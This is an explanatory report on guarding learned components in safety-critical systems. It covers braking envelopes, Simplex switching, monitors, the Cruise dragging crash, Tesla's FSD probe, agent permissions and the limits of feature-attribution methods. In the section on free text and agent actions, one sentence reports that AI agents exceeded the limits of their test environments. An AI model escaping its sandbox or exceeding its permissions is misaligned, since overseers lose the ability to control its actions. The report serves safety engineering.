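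Under limits like these, the system carries on whatever the component outputs, so nothing has to check whether the output is right. Adelard treats this ability to tolerate any failure of the AI as one of three possible claims in a safety justification. The other two are that other parts of the system, or people, prevent the hazard, and that the AI removes more serious risks than it adds.

To claim that a system can tolerate any output in a given range, engineers must show that every combination of outputs is safe. Suppose a network controls the flow of water into and out of a tank, each between 0 and 10 litres per second. With the inlet fully open and the outlet closed, an empty 6,000-litre tank fills in ten minutes and then overflows. No fixed range prevents this without also ruling out useful settings, because whether the inlet should be open depends on how full the tank is.

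Adelard adds that a random number generator inside the same limits would be just as safe. Engineers may therefore be able to use the limits to show that the risk is tolerable, but they still need evidence that the learned component does its job better than a conventional one.

Engineers can also check an answer before anyone acts on it. An AI might propose thousands of designs for a part, and ordinary engineering software can then calculate whether each one would break under load. Adelard thinks this may justify using an AI with a very high failure rate, because one good design is enough. This approach works only where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and where there is time to check. Engineers can also restrict an AI's authority. In the IET's example, an AI assistant that approves work might need a person's agreement to approve safety-related activities.

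### A safety envelope for braking

A safety envelope is a limit that changes with the state of the system. Hobbs and colleagues explain it with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For a car driving towards a wall, that is every state in which it has not hit the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can stay in the constraint set from then on. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because no brakes could stop it in time.

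A guard has to keep the system in the safe set. If it waits until the system reaches the edge of the constraint set, it will act too late.

Suppose a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to engage, and they then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of $v$, the car travels $0.5v$ metres before the brakes engage and $v^2/12$ metres while braking. The highest speed from which it can still stop is the solution of

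$0.5v + \dfrac{v^2}{12} = 60$

Multiplying by 12 and rearranging gives

$v^2 + 6v - 720 = 0, \qquad (v - 24)(v + 30) = 0$

A negative speed makes no sense here, so the cap is 24 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car would cover 12 metres before the brakes engage and 48 metres while they slow it down.

The guard compares this cap with the speed the learned planner has chosen, and passes on the lower of the two. If the planner outputs 15, the car drives at 15. If the planner outputs 30, or 300, the car gets 24. As the gap closes, the cap falls:

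| Gap to the obstacle | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 90 m | 30 m/s |
| 60 m | 24 m/s |
| 36 m | 18 m/s |
| 18 m | 12 m/s |
| 6 m | 6 m/s |

If the car kept going at 24 metres per second for one more second, the gap would shrink to 36 metres, where the cap is 18 metres per second. The car would not have touched anything yet, but even if it started braking at that moment, it would hit the obstacle at about 17 metres per second.

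The calculation does not use the planner's weights, its training data or the reasons for its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this independence one of the main benefits of such guards, because engineers do not need to verify the guard again when they change the controller it protects. This matters a great deal when they keep retraining the controller. A retrained planner may drive better or worse, but the guard still limits it to 24 metres per second when the gap is 60 metres. All of this assumes that the guard has the right figures for the gap, the delay and the brakes.

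### Switching to a backup controller

A speed cap adjusts only one number, but engineers can also switch from the learned controller to a simpler one when the learned controller is about to make the system unsafe. This design is called the Simplex architecture. It is a form of run-time assurance, a general name for mechanisms that check a controller's commands while the system runs and change the unsafe ones.

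*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in one line:

$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the main controller's command and $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's.

In the braking example, the backup is full braking, which stops the car from 24 metres per second in 60 metres. Suppose the guard runs every 0.1 seconds and the planner holds that speed, so the car moves 2.4 metres between checks. When the gap to the obstacle is 63 metres, the guard predicts a gap of 60.6 metres at the next check. That is enough room to stop, so the planner stays in control. At the next check, the guard predicts a gap of 58.2 metres, which is too short, so it switches to the backup immediately.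 The gap is still 60.6 metres at that point, so the car stops 0.6 metres short of the obstacle.

This works because the backup's job is much easier than the planner's. The planner has to drive the whole journey, but the backup only has to bring the car into a safe state, which it can do by braking. Adelard doubts that engineers could usually provide a conventional system that does the learned component's whole job, so it expects a handover to end in a safe state or with a person taking control.

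Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list some less drastic responses in safety-case templates that Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A guard might correct a vehicle's course for a moment, slow it down, pause the operation or send the vehicle back to its starting point. Bloomfield and colleagues build the guards and these responses from conventional software, reasoning that engineers need more confidence in a guard than in the component it checks, and that machine learning could make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify.

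The difficult part of the design is finding where the safe set ends. For a car and a fixed obstacle, this takes one quadratic equation, but an aircraft can roll, climb, turn and stall, and may have no such formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which engineers choose a backup manoeuvre beforehand and use it to define the safe set indirectly. Before passing on a command, the computer simulates the manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to. If the simulated aircraft recovers, the command goes through. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance but needs more computation during flight.

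Other designs, called filters, change a command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. If the planner commands an acceleration slightly above the safe limit, the filter lowers it to that limit. This gives a smoother ride than sudden full braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) nevertheless prefers Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power. It reports that filters can make rapid back-and-forth corrections, that designs which blend two controllers are difficult to certify, and that calculating every state the system could reach takes too much computation. With Simplex, however, engineers also have to decide when to give control back to the main controller.

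### What a monitor can watch

Each of these guards needs a monitor to trigger it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues divide monitors into three types by what they watch, and Adelard uses the same division in its 2026 report for the nuclear regulator.

| Type | What it watches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | The inputs and surroundings | A light sensor that keeps a camera-guided drone on the ground after dark |
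| Health monitor | The component's internal state | A check on whether the answer changes when the input changes slightly |
| Behaviour monitor | The outputs | The braking cap, or a range for a valve |

A behaviour monitor matches the IET's advice most closely because it acts on the output itself. Its strength is that it can work without any information about what happens inside the network.

An environment monitor controls when the learned component may operate. It suits conditions that a simple sensor can measure, such as darkness. Adelard points out that it can be much harder to tell whether a given photograph meets the lighting conditions a detector was designed for. Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and checking that they are on.

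Health monitors are less independent. Adelard says almost all of them are part of the learned component or depend on its outputs, so they share many of its problems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe one that makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mainly changing the features that matter most to the answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 19 of 20 copies still produce "cyclist", the score is 0.95. A low score is a useful warning that the answer is fragile, but an answer with a high score can still be wrong.

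One device can do more than one of these jobs. A geofence uses satellite positioning to keep a vehicle inside a set area, which limits where it can go and keeps it on the streets its developers collected data for.

Adelard describes the ideal operating range as lying where the system is both safe and effective. Both conditions matter because a car that never moves is very unlikely to hit anyone but is useless for transport.

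### Guards in buildings and aircraft

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller that ran the cooling plants of two real sites, a university campus and a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which machines to switch on, to use as little energy as possible.

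Several layers limited what it could do. Each setting had a fixed range, and the controller considered only settings within it. From 100,000 valid combinations, it then discarded those likely to break one of 24 limits on measurements such as temperatures. To do this it used an ensemble of networks, which gave an average prediction $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each limit $u$. A combination survived only if

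$\mu + \alpha\sigma \leq u$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of caution. Suppose the networks predict a water temperature of 6.5 degrees with a spread of 0.4, and the limit is 7. With $\alpha = 1$, the total is 6.9 and the combination survives. With $\alpha = 2$, the total is 7.3 and the controller discards it. (The temperatures are illustrative.)

Unlike the fixed ranges, the temperature limits hold only if the networks' predictions are right, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. So this layer does more to justify trust in the component than to guard against its errors. The building-management system was the outer guard. It ran its own safety checks on every command and could change the command before it reached the equipment. Operators could also switch back to the rule-based controller that normally ran the plant. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the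 learned controller handed back control automatically when none of its available actions was safe.

The researchers retrained the networks every day, which would have been hard to justify if the plant's safety had depended on fully testing each new version. To compare energy use fairly, they alternated daily between the learned controller and the rule-based one. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. These results are good evidence that a learned component can be useful inside strict limits, but much weaker evidence about rare dangerous failures, because there were only two trials and the operators could tolerate small violations of the temperature limits.

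Since autumn 2014, some American F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

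The controller in this case was a person, not a neural network, which makes it a good test of the idea that a guard can work without modelling what it guards. The system could work from the aircraft's path and the position of the ground, without any information that the pilot was unconscious, or why. A single rescue doesn't show how often the system works, though. The ground is also unusually easy to guard against because it doesn't move, whereas a guard for a car in city traffic has to detect moving hazards.

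## When do output limits fail, and what do they cost?

An output limit works only if the guard has correct information about its surroundings, engineers can define what is safe, and the system has a safe state to move into. The guard must also not fail at the same time as the component it guards. The F-16 that recovered itself over Arizona met these conditions, but a car in city traffic or a language model writing free text may not.

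### Guards that depend on perception

The braking cap depends on the gap to the obstacle, which in a car often comes from a neural network. Suppose the network reports 60 metres when the real gap is 45. The guard allows 24 metres per second, which is correct for 60 metres. Even if the car starts to brake at that moment, it covers 12 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 33 metres for slowing down. Its speed at the obstacle is

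$v = \sqrt{24^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 33} = \sqrt{180} \approx 13 \text{ metres per second}$

or about 48 kilometres per hour. If the network misses the obstacle completely, the guard does not impose a cap at all.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge a guard needs. A domain model, which engineers can write down and check, covers how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking. A local model covers what is around the car now and usually comes from learned perception. If the guard and the planner share a local model that leaves out a pedestrian, the guard cannot protect her.

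A car can detect a person and still fail to predict her path if its model of its surroundings keeps changing. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two, and later classified her as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again, so it never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say the car combined its sensor data particularly poorly, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the better methods now in use.

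Engineers can make a guard verifiable by giving it simpler perception, such as a radar that detects obstructions without identifying them. Such a guard covers fewer hazards than a more capable one that they cannot verify. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

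### Free text and long sequences of actions

For a car approaching a wall, an inequality defines which states are safe, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for free text. A maintenance assistant's instruction to "close valve 12 before opening valve 14" may be good advice on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday, when another valve is out of service. A filter that searches for forbidden words will let it through on both days.

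Plans with many steps cause a similar problem. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions available to a fully autonomous AI, let alone work out which are safe. A monitor can then react only after the system has entered an unsafe state. That may be soon enough if a tank is slowly overfilling, but it is too late if an email has already been sent.

A language-model agent is a program that turns a model's output into actions, such as reading a file, sending a message or running code. Engineers can limit these actions with permissions, which ordinary software outside the model enforces. If the agent has no permission to delete files, the software refuses every request to delete one, however the model words it. Telling the model not to delete files is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

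Permissions are easier to define than safe content because there are far fewer cases to consider. For example, an agent might have 20 possible commands, and engineers can consider each one. But if a message has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible versions, and whether a version is harmful depends on facts outside the message. Allowing an agent to email only one customer limits who receives the message, but doesn't ensure that the advice in it is right.

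Permissions also become harder to set when actions combine. An agent may be able to read confidential files or send messages outside the company. Either permission may be safe alone, but an agent with both can leak the files. Engineers can add an interlock that blocks outside messages once the agent has opened a confidential file, but they have to think of that combination first. An agent with 20 commands can carry out about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps. Some single permissions are also very broad. An agent that can run any program can do whatever those programs can do, so engineers have to limit the computer and network it runs on.

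OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded the limits of their test environments. Engineers therefore need to test the software that enforces permissions as carefully as any other safeguard.

Adelard suggests testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system. This can reveal a dangerous combination of actions that nobody thought to prohibit, as long as the copy behaves like the original. Unless methods for assuring AI components improve greatly, Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour is safe, either because the task has no bearing on safety or because there are firm outside constraints, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

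### The Cruise crash and the missing safe state

Many guards respond to danger by stopping the system or moving it out of the way. On 2 October 2023, a response of this kind seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

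Koopman (2024) reconstructed this sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The pull-over was a safety measure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on where the impact had occurred, who else was involved and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

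It would have been safer for the car to stay where it was, but the software could not recognise this without detecting the person underneath. Staying still after every collision would not solve the problem, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move out of the way.

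The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. A much simpler check ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel began to slip, and the slip triggered a mode that stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This supports using simple physical measurements in guards, although this one took effect about four seconds after the dragging began, and the car needed another three to stop.

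Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A short delay might have let them keep it still.

The commissioned reports are limited evidence. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, mainly covers the company's dealings with officials and leaves vehicle safety to engineers. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light. The details of the dragging are still credible because they make the company that paid for the reports look bad.

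Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car would have stayed still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary from the American road-safety regulator, records that the investigation ended in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

### When guard and component fail together

If a learned component produces 1 unsafe output in 1,000 and its guard misses 1 in 10,000 of these, multiplying the rates as before gives 1 in 10 million, but only if the two fail independently. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe outputs have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as low sun shining into a camera that both rely on. The rate becomes

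$\dfrac{1}{1{,}000} \times \left(0.01 + 0.99 \times \dfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right) \approx \dfrac{1}{100{,}000}$

which is about 100 times worse. Improving the guard in other conditions would hardly help. Even if it caught every other unsafe output, the shared cause alone would still let through 1 in 100,000.

Engineers can try to measure how often the guard misses an unsafe output. If they observe 300 unsafe outputs and the guard catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. If 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe, this takes about 300,000 outputs. But to keep missed unsafe outputs below 1 in 10 million outputs, the guard must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the unsafe ones. Showing this takes about 30,000 unsafe outputs, and therefore about 30 million outputs in all, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers could save time by creating unsafe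 outputs artificially, but these might lack the cause that makes the guard miss real ones.

This calculation illustrates why Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that a guard and a component fail independently. They also see no strong reason to assume this independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and such cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them. However, they accept that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is missing.

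A possible example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which assists a driver who must stay attentive. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It added a monitor, the "degradation detection system", to recognise when the cameras could not see well. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

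The regulator upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, lists nine possibly related incidents, one of them fatal. According to the regulator, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In many of the crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If these concerns prove correct, the same poor visibility impaired both the driving system and the monitor meant to warn about it.

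Tesla's own analysis found that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the incidents. NHTSA was still investigating in July, when it requested more data from the company in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The case is evidence that a monitor and a driving system can fail together, but it doesn't show how often they do, because a count of nine suspected failures doesn't include the times the monitor worked.

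### The cost of a limit

A guard that allows for errors in its information has to be more cautious. If the reported gap might be 15 metres too long, the guard must subtract 15 metres before it calculates the cap:

| Reported gap | Cap if the gap is exact | Cap with a 15-metre margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 30 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 60 m | 24 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 36 m | 18 m/s | 13 m/s |
| 18 m | 12 m/s | 4 m/s |
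| 6 m | 6 m/s | 0 m/s |

The margin costs little on an open road, but in a traffic jam the car would stop 15 metres behind every stationary vehicle.

Engineers could also limit a component's inputs to those they have already tested, but Adelard warns that this would severely reduce the benefit of using AI, which comes partly from handling cases that are not in the data.

False alarms are another drawback. As an illustration, suppose a guard checks for danger 10 times a second and brakes by mistake on 1 check in a million. At 36,000 checks an hour, it brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If the planner produces a dangerous speed once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 false alarms for every real one. To reduce these, the guard could wait for five alarms in a row before braking, but at 24 metres per second the car travels 12 metres in that half second.

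False readings can have ordinary causes. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in cameras and spurious radar reflections from manhole covers. They also note that emergency braking can cause severe harm if the system carries it out wrongly. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a recall record, covers up to 1,194 Cruise vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Braking is not always the cautious choice, because the driver behind may not be able to stop.

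A guard that reacts too readily also constrains the rest of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a planner that finds a safe, efficient manoeuvre but has to choose a worse one because the first would set off the emergency brake.

Limits can make an AI's risk tolerable without making the AI useful, as Adelard's random number generator showed, so all these drawbacks affect whether it is worth using. A fair comparison is between the AI and a conventional alternative as they would run in practice, with their guards switched on. A learned controller that saves 10 per cent of a plant's energy in unrestricted trials may save only 2 per cent within its limits, and that saving might not pay for the extra monitoring and testing.

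### Layers, different sensors and narrower conditions

Engineers can reduce some of these problems by adding a second guard with its own sensors. Suppose each of two obstacle detectors misses 1 obstacle in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 clear scene in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the car combines their outputs:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
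| Use one detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if either detects something | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Brake only if both do | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Neither way of combining them improves both columns, and shared causes would make the best figures in the table worse.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a car with three layers of control. The main driving system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system, which registers only an unidentified obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. The safety system between them also treats the object as an obstruction, but detects it earlier and can change lanes.

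Layers can also check the local model for consistency. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a perception system that constantly predicts its next sensor readings and treats a large error as a "surprise" that needs explaining. If a vehicle suddenly disappears from view, the system might infer that another vehicle is hiding it and drive more cautiously. A check like this could have been useful in the Cruise crash. A person a few feet away cannot suddenly disappear, yet the taxi's software stopped tracking the woman continuously two seconds before hitting her.

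The evidence for such designs is still weak. Bloomfield and Rushby say a car with two different perception systems but no conventional emergency guard has only "weak" assurance, which they loosely equate with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. For fatal accidents, they want a rate closer to 1 in a billion. Extra layers can make emergencies less frequent, but a very strong safety claim still depends on a final conventional guard that covers every serious hazard.

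Restricting the operating domain leaves a simple guard with fewer hazards to cover. Driving on a motorway or in a traffic jam, for instance, is more predictable than driving on city streets. The drawback is that the system has to disengage or hand over to a person whenever it leaves the permitted conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into smaller parts, called micro-ODDs, and giving each its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the emergency brake. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car gently. This should cause fewer false alarms and less abrupt braking than using one guard for all conditions. But another detector must identify the conditions, and if it mistakes a motorway for dense traffic, it will select a guard that cannot see far enough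 ahead to stop the car in time.

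## What can methods that score the inputs tell an engineer?

A guard can work even when engineers don't know the reasons for an output, but some hazards, such as pedestrians crossing a busy street, have no conventional guard. For these hazards, engineers have to rely partly on the learned component itself, so they want to know what its decisions depend on. The most common tools for this produce an attribution, which scores each input feature by its share in an output. An attribution can suggest where to look for a fault, but it is much less useful for predicting what the component would do if an input changed.

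In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. The methods in this section are local, so an engineer who applies one to a photograph of a cyclist has to apply it again to the next photograph.

### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input:

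$\text{score}_i = \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$

Training uses a similar calculation, but for the weights instead of the inputs. In the braking network, the scores are the same as the weights, 0.8 for the growing image and 0.2 for the brake lights. For a photograph, software scores every pixel and displays the scores as a heat map, known as a saliency map. The map shows only which pixels would affect the output most if they changed very slightly.

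Larger changes can have quite different effects. Suppose a component's output is $2x$ until $x$ reaches 0.5, and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 1$ the gradient is zero, yet removing the input altogether would cut the output from 1 to 0. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the total change in the input:

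$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \dfrac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the input scores 1, which is the full difference it makes to the output. With several features, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

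One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Another, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the layers. A third, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, so it marks regions rather than single pixels.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's weights. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the coefficients as scores. The scores therefore describe the simple formula that best imitates the model near this input.

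Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP is a widely used set of methods for calculating or approximating them for machine learning models. For example, suppose two components each return an urgency score and brake if it is above 35. Feature A is present if the vehicle ahead is growing quickly in the image, and feature B is present if its brake lights are on.

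| Features present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A alone | 30 | 40 |
| B alone | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

Shapley values explain the output of 60 by starting with neither feature and adding them one at a time. In the first model, adding A first raises the output by 20, from 10 to 30. Adding A after B raises it by 40, from 20 to 60. The Shapley value of A is the average, 30. B adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to 50, the whole rise from 10 to 60.

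In the second model, A adds 30 and B adds 20 in either order. The scores are again 30 and 20.

Now suppose the car comes up behind a lorry with broken brake lights, so only A is present. The first model returns 30 and the car carries on. The second returns 40 and the car brakes. The two models have identical Shapley values, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them. In the first model, the two features together add 20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra 20 equally between them. B's score of 20 is an average over the two orders in which the features can be added, but the first model's output falls by 30 when B is removed. An engineer who wants to know how a component behaves when brake lights are missing should test it on that case.

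With $p$ features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$\phi_i = \displaystyle\sum_{S} \dfrac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, so in practice software evaluates only a sample of them. It also has to replace each "absent" feature, often with a value from another record in the training data. This can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

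### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A program might look for the nearest input $x'$ on the other side of the threshold:

$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \leq 35$

where $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the original input. With both features present, "the car would not have braked if the lights had been off" is true of the first model and false of the second. The counterfactual therefore separates two models that the Shapley values could not, and anyone can check it with a single run.

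However, it covers only that one change. In the first model, removing A would also have stopped the car from braking, so a program that reports one counterfactual leaves out the other. For photographs, the search must also be limited to changes that people can recognise, or it may return an adversarial example.

### Do heat maps depend on the network?

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only have memorised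 its examples, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained network. In the Integrated Gradients maps, people could still make out the bird in a photograph after several stages of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new scores, counting plus and minus signs, dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outlines came from the photograph and showed little about the network.

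Later work made these results look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that the similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

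So failing the original test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it is also weak evidence in a method's favour, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to generate random dots would pass. Maps from larger networks are also not consistently better at marking the right part of an image, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

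### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The data scientists mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down.

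The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict reoffending risk. For multiple defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of those facts. The top-five lists overlapped more, but any two lists of five facts chosen from seven must share at least three. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

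For images, some pairs of methods agreed much more closely than others. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. In the first braking model, A has a Shapley value of 30, and removing it lowers the output by 40. A simplified version of LIME that halves a copy's weight for each missing feature gives A about 33. All three numbers are correct, but a user who wants to know how important A is and hasn't decided what "important" means can't tell which one to use. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of choosing.

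More recent benchmarks have not found a single best method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests methods on artificial and real tables of data, concludes that none is best in all conditions, although it also proposes a new method. Comparing methods is difficult partly because researchers measure faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the computation behind it, in several ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two of them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top-scoring features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, and should be small.

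These two can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a component adds 40 to its output if either the left or the right brake light is on, and 20 if the vehicle is growing in the image. With all three features present, the output is 60. One explanation names the left light as the most important feature and another names the growing image:

| Feature named | Drop if removed | Drop if only this is kept |
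|---|---|---|
| Left brake light | 0 | 20 |
| Growing image | 20 | 40 |

Sufficiency favours the left light, but comprehensiveness favours the growing image because the right light makes up for the loss of the left one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats reversals like this as a practical problem for developers and auditors, who can get opposite rankings of the same two explanations. An engineer who reads that a method is "faithful" therefore needs to ask which measure was used.

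Attributions may also be better at finding important features than at showing the direction of their effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers altered each feature, measured the effect and compared it with the feature's SHAP score. The scores had a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.3 with the size of the effect, but close to zero with its direction. The coefficients of a simple linear model were better at predicting direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

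### What the scores cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot guarantee better answers than guessing to questions such as "would raising this feature raise the output?" Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

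The theorem also needs conditions on the data and the models:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input in question.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, any rule for turning the scores into a yes or no answer satisfies

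$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule says "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance that it says "no" when that is correct. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can score above 0.5 on one without scoring below 0.5 on the other.

Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only income. It outputs 0.6 for an applicant and averages 0.4 over the baseline, so any complete method must give income a score of +0.2. That score is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's result. The general proof also relies on the score being independent of the model's behaviour near the applicant. It keeps that behaviour fixed and changes the model's behaviour far away to give the score any chosen value.

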